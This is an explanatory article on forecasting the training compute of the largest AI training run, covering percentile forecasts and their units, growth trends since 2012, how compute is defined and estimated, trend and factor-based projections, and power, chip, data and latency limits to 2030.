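# Forecasting the largest AI training run: percentile ranges, how they widen with time, and how they are scored

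## Training compute and percentile forecasts

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train one artificial intelligence (AI) system. The record run is the training run with the most compute up to a given date, and its compute has grown roughly two-billion-fold since 2012. Since 2018, researchers and forecasting groups have tried to predict how large the record run will be by some future date. Their forecasts usually give three values rather than one: the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. The eventual outcome has a 25 percent chance of falling below the first, a 50 percent chance of falling below the second, and a 75 percent chance of falling below the third. The 25th and 75th percentiles are also called quartiles.

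Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is a typical case. Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast the answers to factual questions, opened the question on 14 January 2021, closed it to new forecasts on 14 March 2025 and scheduled its final settlement for the end of 2030. The question covers several dates. For one that had not yet arrived, the forecasters' combined answer was 7.02 million, 71.9 million and 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days.

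Under this forecast, there is a 25% chance that the largest training run by that date will have used less than 7.02 million of these units, a 50% chance that it will have used less than 71.9 million, and a 75% chance that it will have used less than 1.1 billion. The remaining 25% covers all larger values, with no upper limit. The three values divide the possible outcomes into four equally likely ranges, so a forecaster who believes them should be equally willing to bet on any of the four.

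The outer two numbers are quartiles, not a floor and a ceiling. Half of the probability lies outside them, so a single outcome outside that range is no evidence of a bad forecast. The average is also much higher than the median. A quarter of the probability here is above 1.1 billion, which alone makes the average at least 275 million, almost four times the median.

### The unit

Computers store fractions and decimals as floating-point numbers, each made up of a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* defines a floating-point operation, or FLOP, as one piece of arithmetic on such numbers. In AI training, that is nearly always an addition or a multiplication. The total computation in a training run is counted in FLOP. The similar term FLOPS, or FLOP/s, means operations per second and measures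 a chip's speed.

The totals are so large that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used a bigger unit when it charted the growth of training compute in 2018. AI Impacts, a research project that reproduces OpenAI's definition, gives the petaflop/s-day as 10^15 operations per second for one day. A day has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 seconds, so

1 petaFLOP/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

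OpenAI rounded a petaFLOP/s-day to 10^20 operations and compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. A run of 1,000 petaFLOP/s-days could be a cluster working at 1,000 petaFLOP/s for one day or at 10 petaFLOP/s for 100 days. OpenAI counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, whatever the numerical precision. It tried to estimate the number of operations the chips actually performed, which is always lower than their rated maximum.

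The "petaFLOPS-day" on Metaculus is the same unit spelled differently. Multiplying by 8.64 × 10^19 converts the three percentiles above to about 6.1 × 10^26, 6.2 × 10^27 and 9.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Forecasters predict training compute because they can roughly measure it and because it tracks things they can't measure. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that maintains a large public database of training runs, calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI keeps a list of models over that threshold.

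### Why the scale is logarithmic

Training compute grows exponentially, so errors in forecasting its growth rate compound. If a forecaster expects the compute of the largest training run to grow fourfold a year and it grows fivefold, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.25 after one year and about 3 after five.

Metaculus's forecast for an earlier date on the same question was smaller, with a median of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days and quartiles of 7,718 and 37,330. The median is about 9,300 above the lower quartile and about 20,400 below the upper one, so the range looks lopsided. But the ratio between the median and each quartile is almost the same, so the middle half of the forecast runs from roughly 17,000 divided by 2.2 to 17,000 multiplied by 2.2.

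On a logarithmic scale, equal factors are equal distances apart. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that turns 10 into that number, so 1,000 becomes 3 and 10,000 becomes 4. Each whole unit is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The three values above become 3.89, 4.23 and 4.57, so the outer two are each 0.34 from the median. Dror Poleg uses Epoch's data to chart the record run on this scale. Growth at a constant yearly factor is a straight line on such a chart, but an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary axis.

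The natural measure of spread on such a scale is the interquartile ratio, the 75th percentile divided by the 25th. It is about 4.8 for the smaller forecast (37,330 ÷ 7,718) and about 157, or 2.2 orders of magnitude, for the larger one (1.1 billion ÷ 7.02 million). The ratio has no unit, so it is the same in FLOP as in petaFLOP/s-days. It also allows a fair comparison between dates. The difference between the quartiles is about 30,000 in the smaller forecast and over a billion in the larger one, but much of that gap comes from the larger size of the later runs.

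If the record grows fivefold a year, a ratio of 4.8 corresponds to about one year of growth and a ratio of 157 to a little over three years. However, the ratio does not reflect the tails of a forecast. In the forecast with a ratio of 4.8, the Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.8 percent chance to a result above one million petaFLOPS-days, about 27 times their upper quartile.

### The record run since 2012

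Most later work on the subject builds on OpenAI's 2018 chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. It runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between the two, and the line of best fit doubled every 3.43 months. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/*d*), which here is about 11. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have produced only a 12-fold rise over the whole period at its usual 18-month doubling.

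That pace did not last. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier, and Alex Lyzhov concluded in 2021 that the doubling time had grown to more than two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found a doubling time of roughly 20 months before 2010 and roughly six months afterwards, a rate of about fourfold a year.

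Sevilla and colleagues argued that the earlier analyses disagreed because both had few data points and fitted a single trend. In their account, from late 2015 a few corporations began training models with 10 to 100 times the compute of the rest, and compute in this upper group then grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. A single line from a modest system in 2012 to a very large one in 2017 is steeper than either trend. The argument is plausible, but the upper group had only 16 models in the main analysis, the researchers picked them partly by judgement, and the interval around the ten-month figure ran from 7.7 to 17.1 months. Among record-setting models alone, they found the same growth rate before and after September 2015.

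Epoch returned to the question in May 2024 with three times as much data. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when released, and found that their compute had grown 5.3 times a year since 2010, slowing to 4.2 times a year after 2018. These figures exclude AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the post-2018 rate to 3.3 times a year. Epoch summarized the growth rate as "4-5x/year". It tentatively suggested that growth slowed because developers before 2018 had been catching up with the hardware already available to them, and runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP then required large dedicated clusters.

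The newest figure is close to the top of that band. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval for the yearly growth factor is 4 to 6.

The table sets these rates beside selected record runs. The value for AlphaGo Zero, 1,800 petaFLOP/s-days, comes from OpenAI's analysis, as reported in iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*. The value for AlexNet is that figure divided by 300,000. The figures for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra are Epoch's. The last column gives the first growth rate that researchers published after each run, if any.

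| Date | System | FLOP | Base-10 logarithm | PetaFLOP/s-days | Next published growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | 17.7 | 0.006 | |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10^23 | 23.2 | 1,800 | doubling every 3.4 months (2012–2018) |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 23.5 | 3,500 | doubling about every 6 months (2010–2022) |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 25.3 | 230,000 | |
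| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 25.7 | 580,000 | 4 to 5 times a year (2010–2024) |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 | 5.8 million | |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | 27.0 | nearly 12 million | 5 times a year (2020–2026) |

The last two rows need some care. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited that estimate as the record in September 2025. A year later, Epoch's online summary of findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. The higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from an October 2026 feature in The New York Times. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that the Times put Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations and that the newspaper's numbers are based on Epoch's estimates.

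A rough check supports the Times. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies them as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip sustained one petaFLOP/s, a little under half of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster would have completed 9 to 12 million petaFLOP/s-days over the run, or 7.8 × 10^26 to 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP. The assumed speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two, particularly if OpenAI used lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster, but 10^27 is still in the right region.

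If both estimates hold, the record only doubled in a little over a year, while growth of fivefold a year would have multiplied it by more than five. From GPT-3 to Astra, the record grew about 3.6-fold a year. This does not refute Epoch's figure, because that figure describes the five largest language models at each point, not the single largest, and because a record moves in jumps. But recent jumps have come late. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP in 2025 to continue the pattern. OpenAI used less than that for GPT-5 and came near 10^27 only with the next generation.

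The difference between nearly 10^27 and 10^27 hardly matters for a percentile forecast on a logarithmic scale, but it can decide the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on whether any model published before 1 June 2027 reaches at least 10^27. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and outside estimates depend on which stages of training the estimator counts.

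## What counts as the largest training run

People who forecast "the largest training run" may mean any of three quantities. The all-time record is the most compute anyone has used for a single run up to a given date. The yearly maximum is the most anyone used for a single run finished in a given year. The published record covers only systems their developers have announced by a given date.

These can differ even in a simple case. Suppose that in year 1 one company finishes and announces a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while a rival finishes a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP in November and announces it the following March. The largest run that anyone finishes in year 2 uses 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer announces it immediately.

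| Quantity | End of year 1 | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All-time record | 8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Yearly maximum | 8 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Published record | 5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |

The 2021 Metaculus question is about the maximum compute "ever used" by each date, which is the all-time record. The RAND Forecasting Initiative goes by a model's publication date, so its question is about the published record. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022) adds the word "estimated", which is more realistic because the true figure for a secret or poorly documented run may never become public.

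### The record as a floor

The all-time record can never fall. If *R* is the record today and *M* is the largest run that anyone will finish between now and the forecast date, the record on that date will be

max(*R*, *M*).

Each percentile of the future record is therefore the larger of today's record and the same percentile of *M*. Suppose the record is 10^27 FLOP, and a forecaster's lower quartile, median and upper quartile for the largest run of the next six months are 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding values for the record are 1.0, 1.2 and 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The ratio of the upper quartile to the lower falls from 4 to 2.4. The forecast is also skewed upward, because the upper quartile is still twice the median but the median is now only 1.2 times the lower quartile.

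Over several years the floor matters less, because most of the probability is well above it. But each year is another chance to set a record. If the largest run has an 80 percent chance of staying below some level in each of three years, and the years are independent, the record has a 0.8^3 = 51 percent chance of staying below it. The 80th percentile for a single year is then roughly the median for the three-year record. In practice the years are not independent, since a chip shortage or an investment boom can last for several of them, so the true chance is between 51 and 80 percent.

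The longer-range Metaculus forecast leans upward: its upper quartile is 15 times its median, while its lower quartile is a tenth of the median. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is just below the lower quartile of 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but the newer estimate of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra is well above it. If the Astra estimate is right and the forecast's date is still ahead, the forecasters gave roughly 30 percent of their probability to outcomes that are now impossible, assuming they spread it evenly between the quartile and the median on a logarithmic scale. Removing those outcomes and scaling up the rest would raise the median from 72 million to about 380 million petaFLOP/s-days, but a new forecast based on the new record and the latest growth rate would be better.

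### One run or a whole project

Developers make many training runs to test designs and settings before the one that produces a finished model. Participants in a 2019 forecasting workshop asked whether an "experiment" meant one run or the whole project. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run because papers often leave out the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief*, on the grounds that the final model contains nothing explicit from the discarded versions.

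The choice makes a large difference. As the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates, companies use most of their research compute for other work, including experiments and models they never release.

The definition of a training run can change which of two models counts as larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 came later and did better on many tasks. The explanation depends on the difference between two stages of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Post-training is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reinforce the behavior that scores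 well.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that they let developers cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed.

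Epoch is fairly confident about which run was larger but much less confident about the exact amounts of compute. Transformer also reported that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, but it cited Epoch, so its report is not independent support. Epoch inferred OpenAI's motives from outside the company.

The order probably reverses if we count compute for the whole project. Epoch thinks that OpenAI used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. This evidence is weaker because those figures cover all of OpenAI's research. The all-time record doesn't change when a company releases a model trained with less compute, so forecasting the record is different from forecasting the compute behind the best model. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4,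 most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

### Which stages of training count

When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Leaving out post-training would hardly have changed the total then, but it would halve the total once the two stages used equal compute. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The article also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

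Epoch's policy is to add the two. But the guide to its database, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, describes a separate column for fine-tuning, which includes any distinct phase of training that starts from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning could fit that description, so anyone who plans to settle a question from the database should specify in advance which columns to add.

Whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data matters less. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took compute equal to about 25 percent of the pretraining budget, which Epoch AI considers a relatively extreme case. Epoch leaves this compute out of its totals, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The EU requires developers to include it, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU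 clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A difference of 25 percent is minor for a forecast whose quartiles are several-fold apart.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", can matter far more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Counting the teacher's compute would make DistilBERT's total more than 30 times larger. Under EU guidelines, regulators look at the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

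Counting the original model's compute toward a model distilled from it makes sense for regulation, since it stops a developer from escaping the rules by shrinking a model. It would be a bad rule for records, because a small model distilled from the record holder would be credited with all of the record holder's compute plus a little of its own, and would become the new record holder. Counting only each model's own pretraining and post-training avoids this.

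### Counting the operations

Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster but less precise. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, and Epoch AI also makes no adjustment. The rule is simple, but it means the record can grow without new hardware. If a chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a developer who switches to 8-bit can double the FLOP of a run of the same length. Forecasters who project growth from the number and speed of chips have to allow for such switches.

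The total can also depend on how operations are counted. Chips often multiply and add in a single instruction. Epoch counts this as two operations, but some measuring software counts it as one and so reports about half as many. Developers also sometimes save memory during training by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The Forum excludes these repeated operations because they don't improve the model.

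### Runs that nobody announces

A run can last for months, and the developer may announce the result much later or never. Read literally, "ever used" includes a model that a company has finished but kept to itself, though in practice outsiders can't count it. Epoch AI bases its model counts on publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. OpenAI's 2018 chart had a similar limit. According to the caption quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, the chart showed only fairly well-known results with enough information for an estimate.

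Apart from estimation errors, the largest known run is therefore a minimum for the largest actual run. Secrecy can also distort the trend. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed large models among the possible reasons why the growth of the largest runs seemed to slow between 2016 and 2022. If companies began to keep their largest models for internal use, the published record could stop rising while the true record continued to grow. Outsiders have difficulty verifying undeclared training runs, a problem the EU's Joint Research Centre discusses in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

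### How outsiders estimate compute

*Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes the two main ways outsiders can estimate training compute when a developer publishes a model but not the compute used to train it.

The more exact method is to count the operations. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a language model processes text in fragments called tokens. To process one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. This makes six operations per parameter per token:

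training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The shortcut can overestimate compute even for models that use all their parameters. The original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, had 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 7.5 billion tokens, counting repeats. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while the layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's guide gives 7.0 × 10^18, mainly because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables that require no arithmetic.

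The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization.

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch puts typical utilization for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. For example, OpenAI reported training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model Image GPT, for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and 30 percent utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

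Sevilla and colleagues could apply both methods to only a few models, and the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. From this, they put the error of most estimates in their 2022 study of compute trends at about a factor of two. But they could make the comparison only for models whose developers had disclosed a good deal, and record runs now often come from companies that disclose much less.

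Epoch's database gives each model a confidence rating, and the ratings allow for much larger errors. The last column below shows Epoch's 90 percent intervals as interquartile ratios, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Rating | Typical basis | 90% interval | Interquartile ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported figures, or details that leave little to assume | 3 times either way | 2.5 |
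| Likely | Some important details missing | 10 times either way | 6.6 |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for unreported details | 31 times either way | 17 |

Epoch rates GPT-4 as speculative because its compute estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. If the error band for that rating is right, people outside OpenAI are less certain of GPT-4's compute than the shorter-range Metaculus forecast, with its interquartile ratio of 4.8, was of the future record. The band may be too wide, though, because Epoch uses only three broad categories and bases each rating on the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and amount of training data.

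When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its test results. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. This works best when all the models turn compute into performance about equally well. GPT-5 shows how the method can fail. A curve fitted to older models would probably have put GPT-5's compute above GPT-4.5's, since GPT-5 scored better on many tests.

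### When the outcome changes or disappears

Estimates also change after publication. Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute* that Epoch may revise its recent figures and those for undisclosed models. If Epoch lowers its estimate for the current record holder, the measured record can fall even though the true record cannot. A forecaster who treats today's estimate as the minimum for future estimates of the record is therefore too confident.

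The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a 10^27 FLOP model has detailed rules for such cases. A developer's own statement overrides Epoch's estimate. If a developer releases a model without a figure, the administrators wait for Epoch's estimate and then settle the question as of the publication date. They ignore Epoch's confidence ratings, so a speculative estimate just over 10^27 counts as much as a firm disclosure. If new information shows that a model published before the question opened in September 2025 had already reached 10^27, they will void the question.

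A forecast can also fail if the body that was supposed to announce the outcome stops doing so. In February 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. The 32 forecasters put the chance at 90 percent. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, almost a year before it was due to close, probably because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order that day, which ended the requirement that developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government.

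The forecasters seem to have been right about the technology, since Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is five times the threshold. But only an official finding could resolve the question. By contrast, the administrators of RAND's question will consult experts or other research organizations if developers are silent and Epoch no longer publishes estimates.

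## Ranges from trends and from component factors

A forecaster can turn past data into percentiles by extending the historical trend in training compute. Another way is to forecast the factors that determine the size of a run, such as the number of chips and the length of training, and multiply them.

### Extending the trend

Because compute grows exponentially, forecasters fit a straight line to its logarithm:

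log10(compute) = *a* + *b* × year.

The slope *b* is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^*b* a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* applies this method to 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out. The slope is 0.68, which means compute grew 4.8-fold a year (90 percent interval 4.1 to 5.6).

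Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, and the end of 2030 is five and a half years later. Extending the trend from there gives

5 × 10^26 × 4.8^5.5 ≈ 2.8 × 10^30 FLOP.

The two ends of the interval give 1.2 × 10^30 and 6.5 × 10^30, only a factor of 5.6 apart. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interquartile ratio is about 2, less than half the 4.8 in the shorter-term Metaculus forecast.

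Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues for using trends as the baseline, which means measuring recent growth, finding out what caused it, and assuming it will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. Epoch therefore expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when the report was written. A thousand times Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10^29 FLOP, less than a fifth of the figure above. Much of the gap comes from the difference in dates. At 4.8-fold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes 4.4 years, so it would arrive around the start of 2030, and another year of growth would multiply the result by almost five.

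### What the slope's interval leaves out

The interval from 4.1 to 5.6 describes how precisely 42 data points determine the slope of a line. With thousands of data points, the interval would be very narrow, even if individual runs were just as unpredictable. A forecast of a single run also has to allow for scatter around the line.

The fit has an R² of 0.91, so the line accounts for 91 percent of the variance in the logarithm of compute. If the 42 models were spread evenly between 2020 and mid-2025, the remaining 9 percent implies that a typical model's compute was about double or half the line's value. Adding this scatter to the uncertainty in the slope raises the interquartile ratio from 2 to about 3.5.

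The choice of starting point and sample matters more. If we start from GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP in autumn 2026 and keep the five largest models' growth rate of 4.8-fold a year, the forecast for the end of 2030 falls to about 8 × 10^29. If we also switch to the growth rate of the record itself, about 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to Astra, it falls to 2.3 × 10^29. The slower rate depends on just two data points, but it describes growth in the largest run, which is what we are forecasting. These reasonable ways of drawing the trend line give forecasts that differ by up to a factor of 12, while the ends of Epoch's interval differ by a factor of 5.6.

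The trend could also break. If growth stayed at 4.8-fold a year until the end of 2027 and then dropped to 2.4-fold, the record at the end of 2030 would be 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP, well below the low end of the range from the slope. A regression assumes a single slope throughout, so the forecaster has to judge the probability of such a break separately. Epoch thinks the most credible causes of a departure from the trend are changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI systems that automate much of AI research. The last could speed growth up.

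Even a modest chance of a break in the trend lowers both quartiles substantially, especially the lower one. With no chance of a break, the quartiles are about 1.5 × 10^30 and 5.2 × 10^30. If the forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to the slowdown just described, they become 6 × 10^29 and 3.9 × 10^30. The lower quartile falls by 60 percent and the upper one by a quarter, and the ratio between them nearly doubles to 6.6.

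### Multiplying the factors

The hardware formula for estimating a finished run, which multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, utilization and duration, also works for future runs. A forecaster who knows more about budgets than about chip orders can replace the first two factors with money:

compute = spending on hardware × peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilization × duration.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra also separated spending from FLOP per dollar in her 2020 model, which extends much further into the future.

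Growth rates multiply in the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Together, these rates give 3.6-fold growth a year, well short of 4.8-fold. Training across several clusters could explain part of the difference, because the run is then not limited to one supercomputer. Epoch notes that the developers of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. But the rates come from different samples and periods, so some of the gap may be noise.

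Uncertainties don't simply multiply. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variance of a sum follows a standard rule:

Var(log compute) = sum of the variances of the log factors + 2 × sum of their covariances.

If the factors are independent, the covariances are zero. The product of two factors that each have an interquartile ratio of 4 then has a ratio of 4^√2, or about 7, because the factors are unlikely to be both unusually high or both unusually low. If they always rise and fall together, the ratio is 16.

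### A worked simulation

The simulation below applies this to ranges based on the inputs in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch presented clusters costing $30 billion, $200 billion and $1 trillion in 2030 as scenarios without probabilities, so treating the outer two as 10th and 90th percentiles is a further assumption. The range for FLOP/s per dollar starts from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023 and applies seven years of Epoch's growth rates for each. Every factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and is independent of the others.

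| Factor in 2030 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the cluster | $30 billion | $173 billion | $1 trillion | 64% |
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 0.9 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 | 25% |
| Utilization | 20% | 35% | 60% | 6% |
| Duration | 100 days | 164 days | 270 days | 5% |

A computer draws a random value for each factor and multiplies the four. One draw might be $100 billion, 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar, 40 percent and 200 days, which makes 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP. After 100,000 draws, it sorts the results and reads off the values a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up. With these inputs the quartiles can also be calculated exactly, and a simulation of that size would come within about one percent of them:

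- 25th percentile: 7.2 × 10^28 FLOP
- median: 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP
- 75th percentile: 7.3 × 10^29 FLOP

The interquartile ratio is 10, five times the ratio from the slope alone. Most of it comes from uncertainty about spending. Knowing the spending exactly would reduce the ratio to 4, while knowing the utilization exactly would reduce it only to 9.4. News about budgets would therefore improve this forecast much more than research on how efficiently chips run.

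The range for spending is also the hardest to defend. Epoch describes its uncertainty about investment in 2030 as a factor of about 300, although its two outer scenarios are only a factor of 33 apart. Using the factor of 300 would raise the interquartile ratio to 27. The inputs to a factor model are also partly judgement. Epoch first used about $300 billion and $2 trillion for the middle and high scenarios, but lowered them when the total power needed to train all the models in its projection came out unreasonably high. It also asked 13 of its staff for forecasts, and the spending scenarios roughly agree with the average answer.

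The range also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. If high spending finances better chips, giving spending and FLOP/s per dollar a correlation of 0.5, the interquartile ratio rises from 10 to 15. If a spending boom instead makes chips scarce and expensive, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the ratio to 6. Both are plausible, and the sign of this correlation changes the range more than all our uncertainty about utilization and duration.

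### Physical limits to 2030

The simulation does not account for whether enough electricity would be available for a trillion-dollar cluster. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that power, chips, data and communication delays would each allow by 2030. For most inputs it chose a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, then ran its own simulation with correlations between inputs. For example, it gave the growth of data center power and the growth of chip production a correlation of 0.5, since a boom would raise both. It gave the length of runs and the rate of chip improvement a correlation of −0.7, since developers have less reason to wait for new hardware when hardware improves slowly. All of its ranges are 80 percent intervals.

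**Power.** Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other overheads. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double their efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

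Epoch then estimated the supply of power. US data centers had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which could grow to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the company with the most chips had a third of that and devoted 80 percent of its share to one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, spread over many sites. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch put the supply for such a run at 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. A single campus would probably have 1 to 5 gigawatts.

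**Chips.** The main limits on AI chip production were the supply of high-bandwidth memory and capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors. Epoch expected production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. In its median projection, the equivalent of 100 million H100s would be available for training, with an interval of 20 million to 400 million. The median would be enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, even after competing companies divided the supply.

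**Data.** Epoch estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text. After adding images and video and allowing for low-quality material and repeated use, it arrived at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens by 2030. To convert tokens to compute, it used the "Chinchilla" rule that developers should train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. A run takes six operations per parameter per token, so with *D* tokens and *D*/20 parameters,

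compute = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*^2.

Compute scales with the square of the data, so a 50-fold range for tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range for compute. Epoch's simulation gave a slightly wider compute range. It left out text generated by AI models, which could relax the data limit but would require more computation.

**Latency.** Developers train a model on one batch of data after another, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. Extra chips can't eliminate the delay at each layer. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Larger models also have more layers and need more data, so at some point the steps no longer fit into the time available. Epoch AI put this limit at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Moving data between chips could limit training runs earlier. Epoch's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale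 Model Training* estimated that developers might reach such limits in about three years, unless they could make batches much larger.

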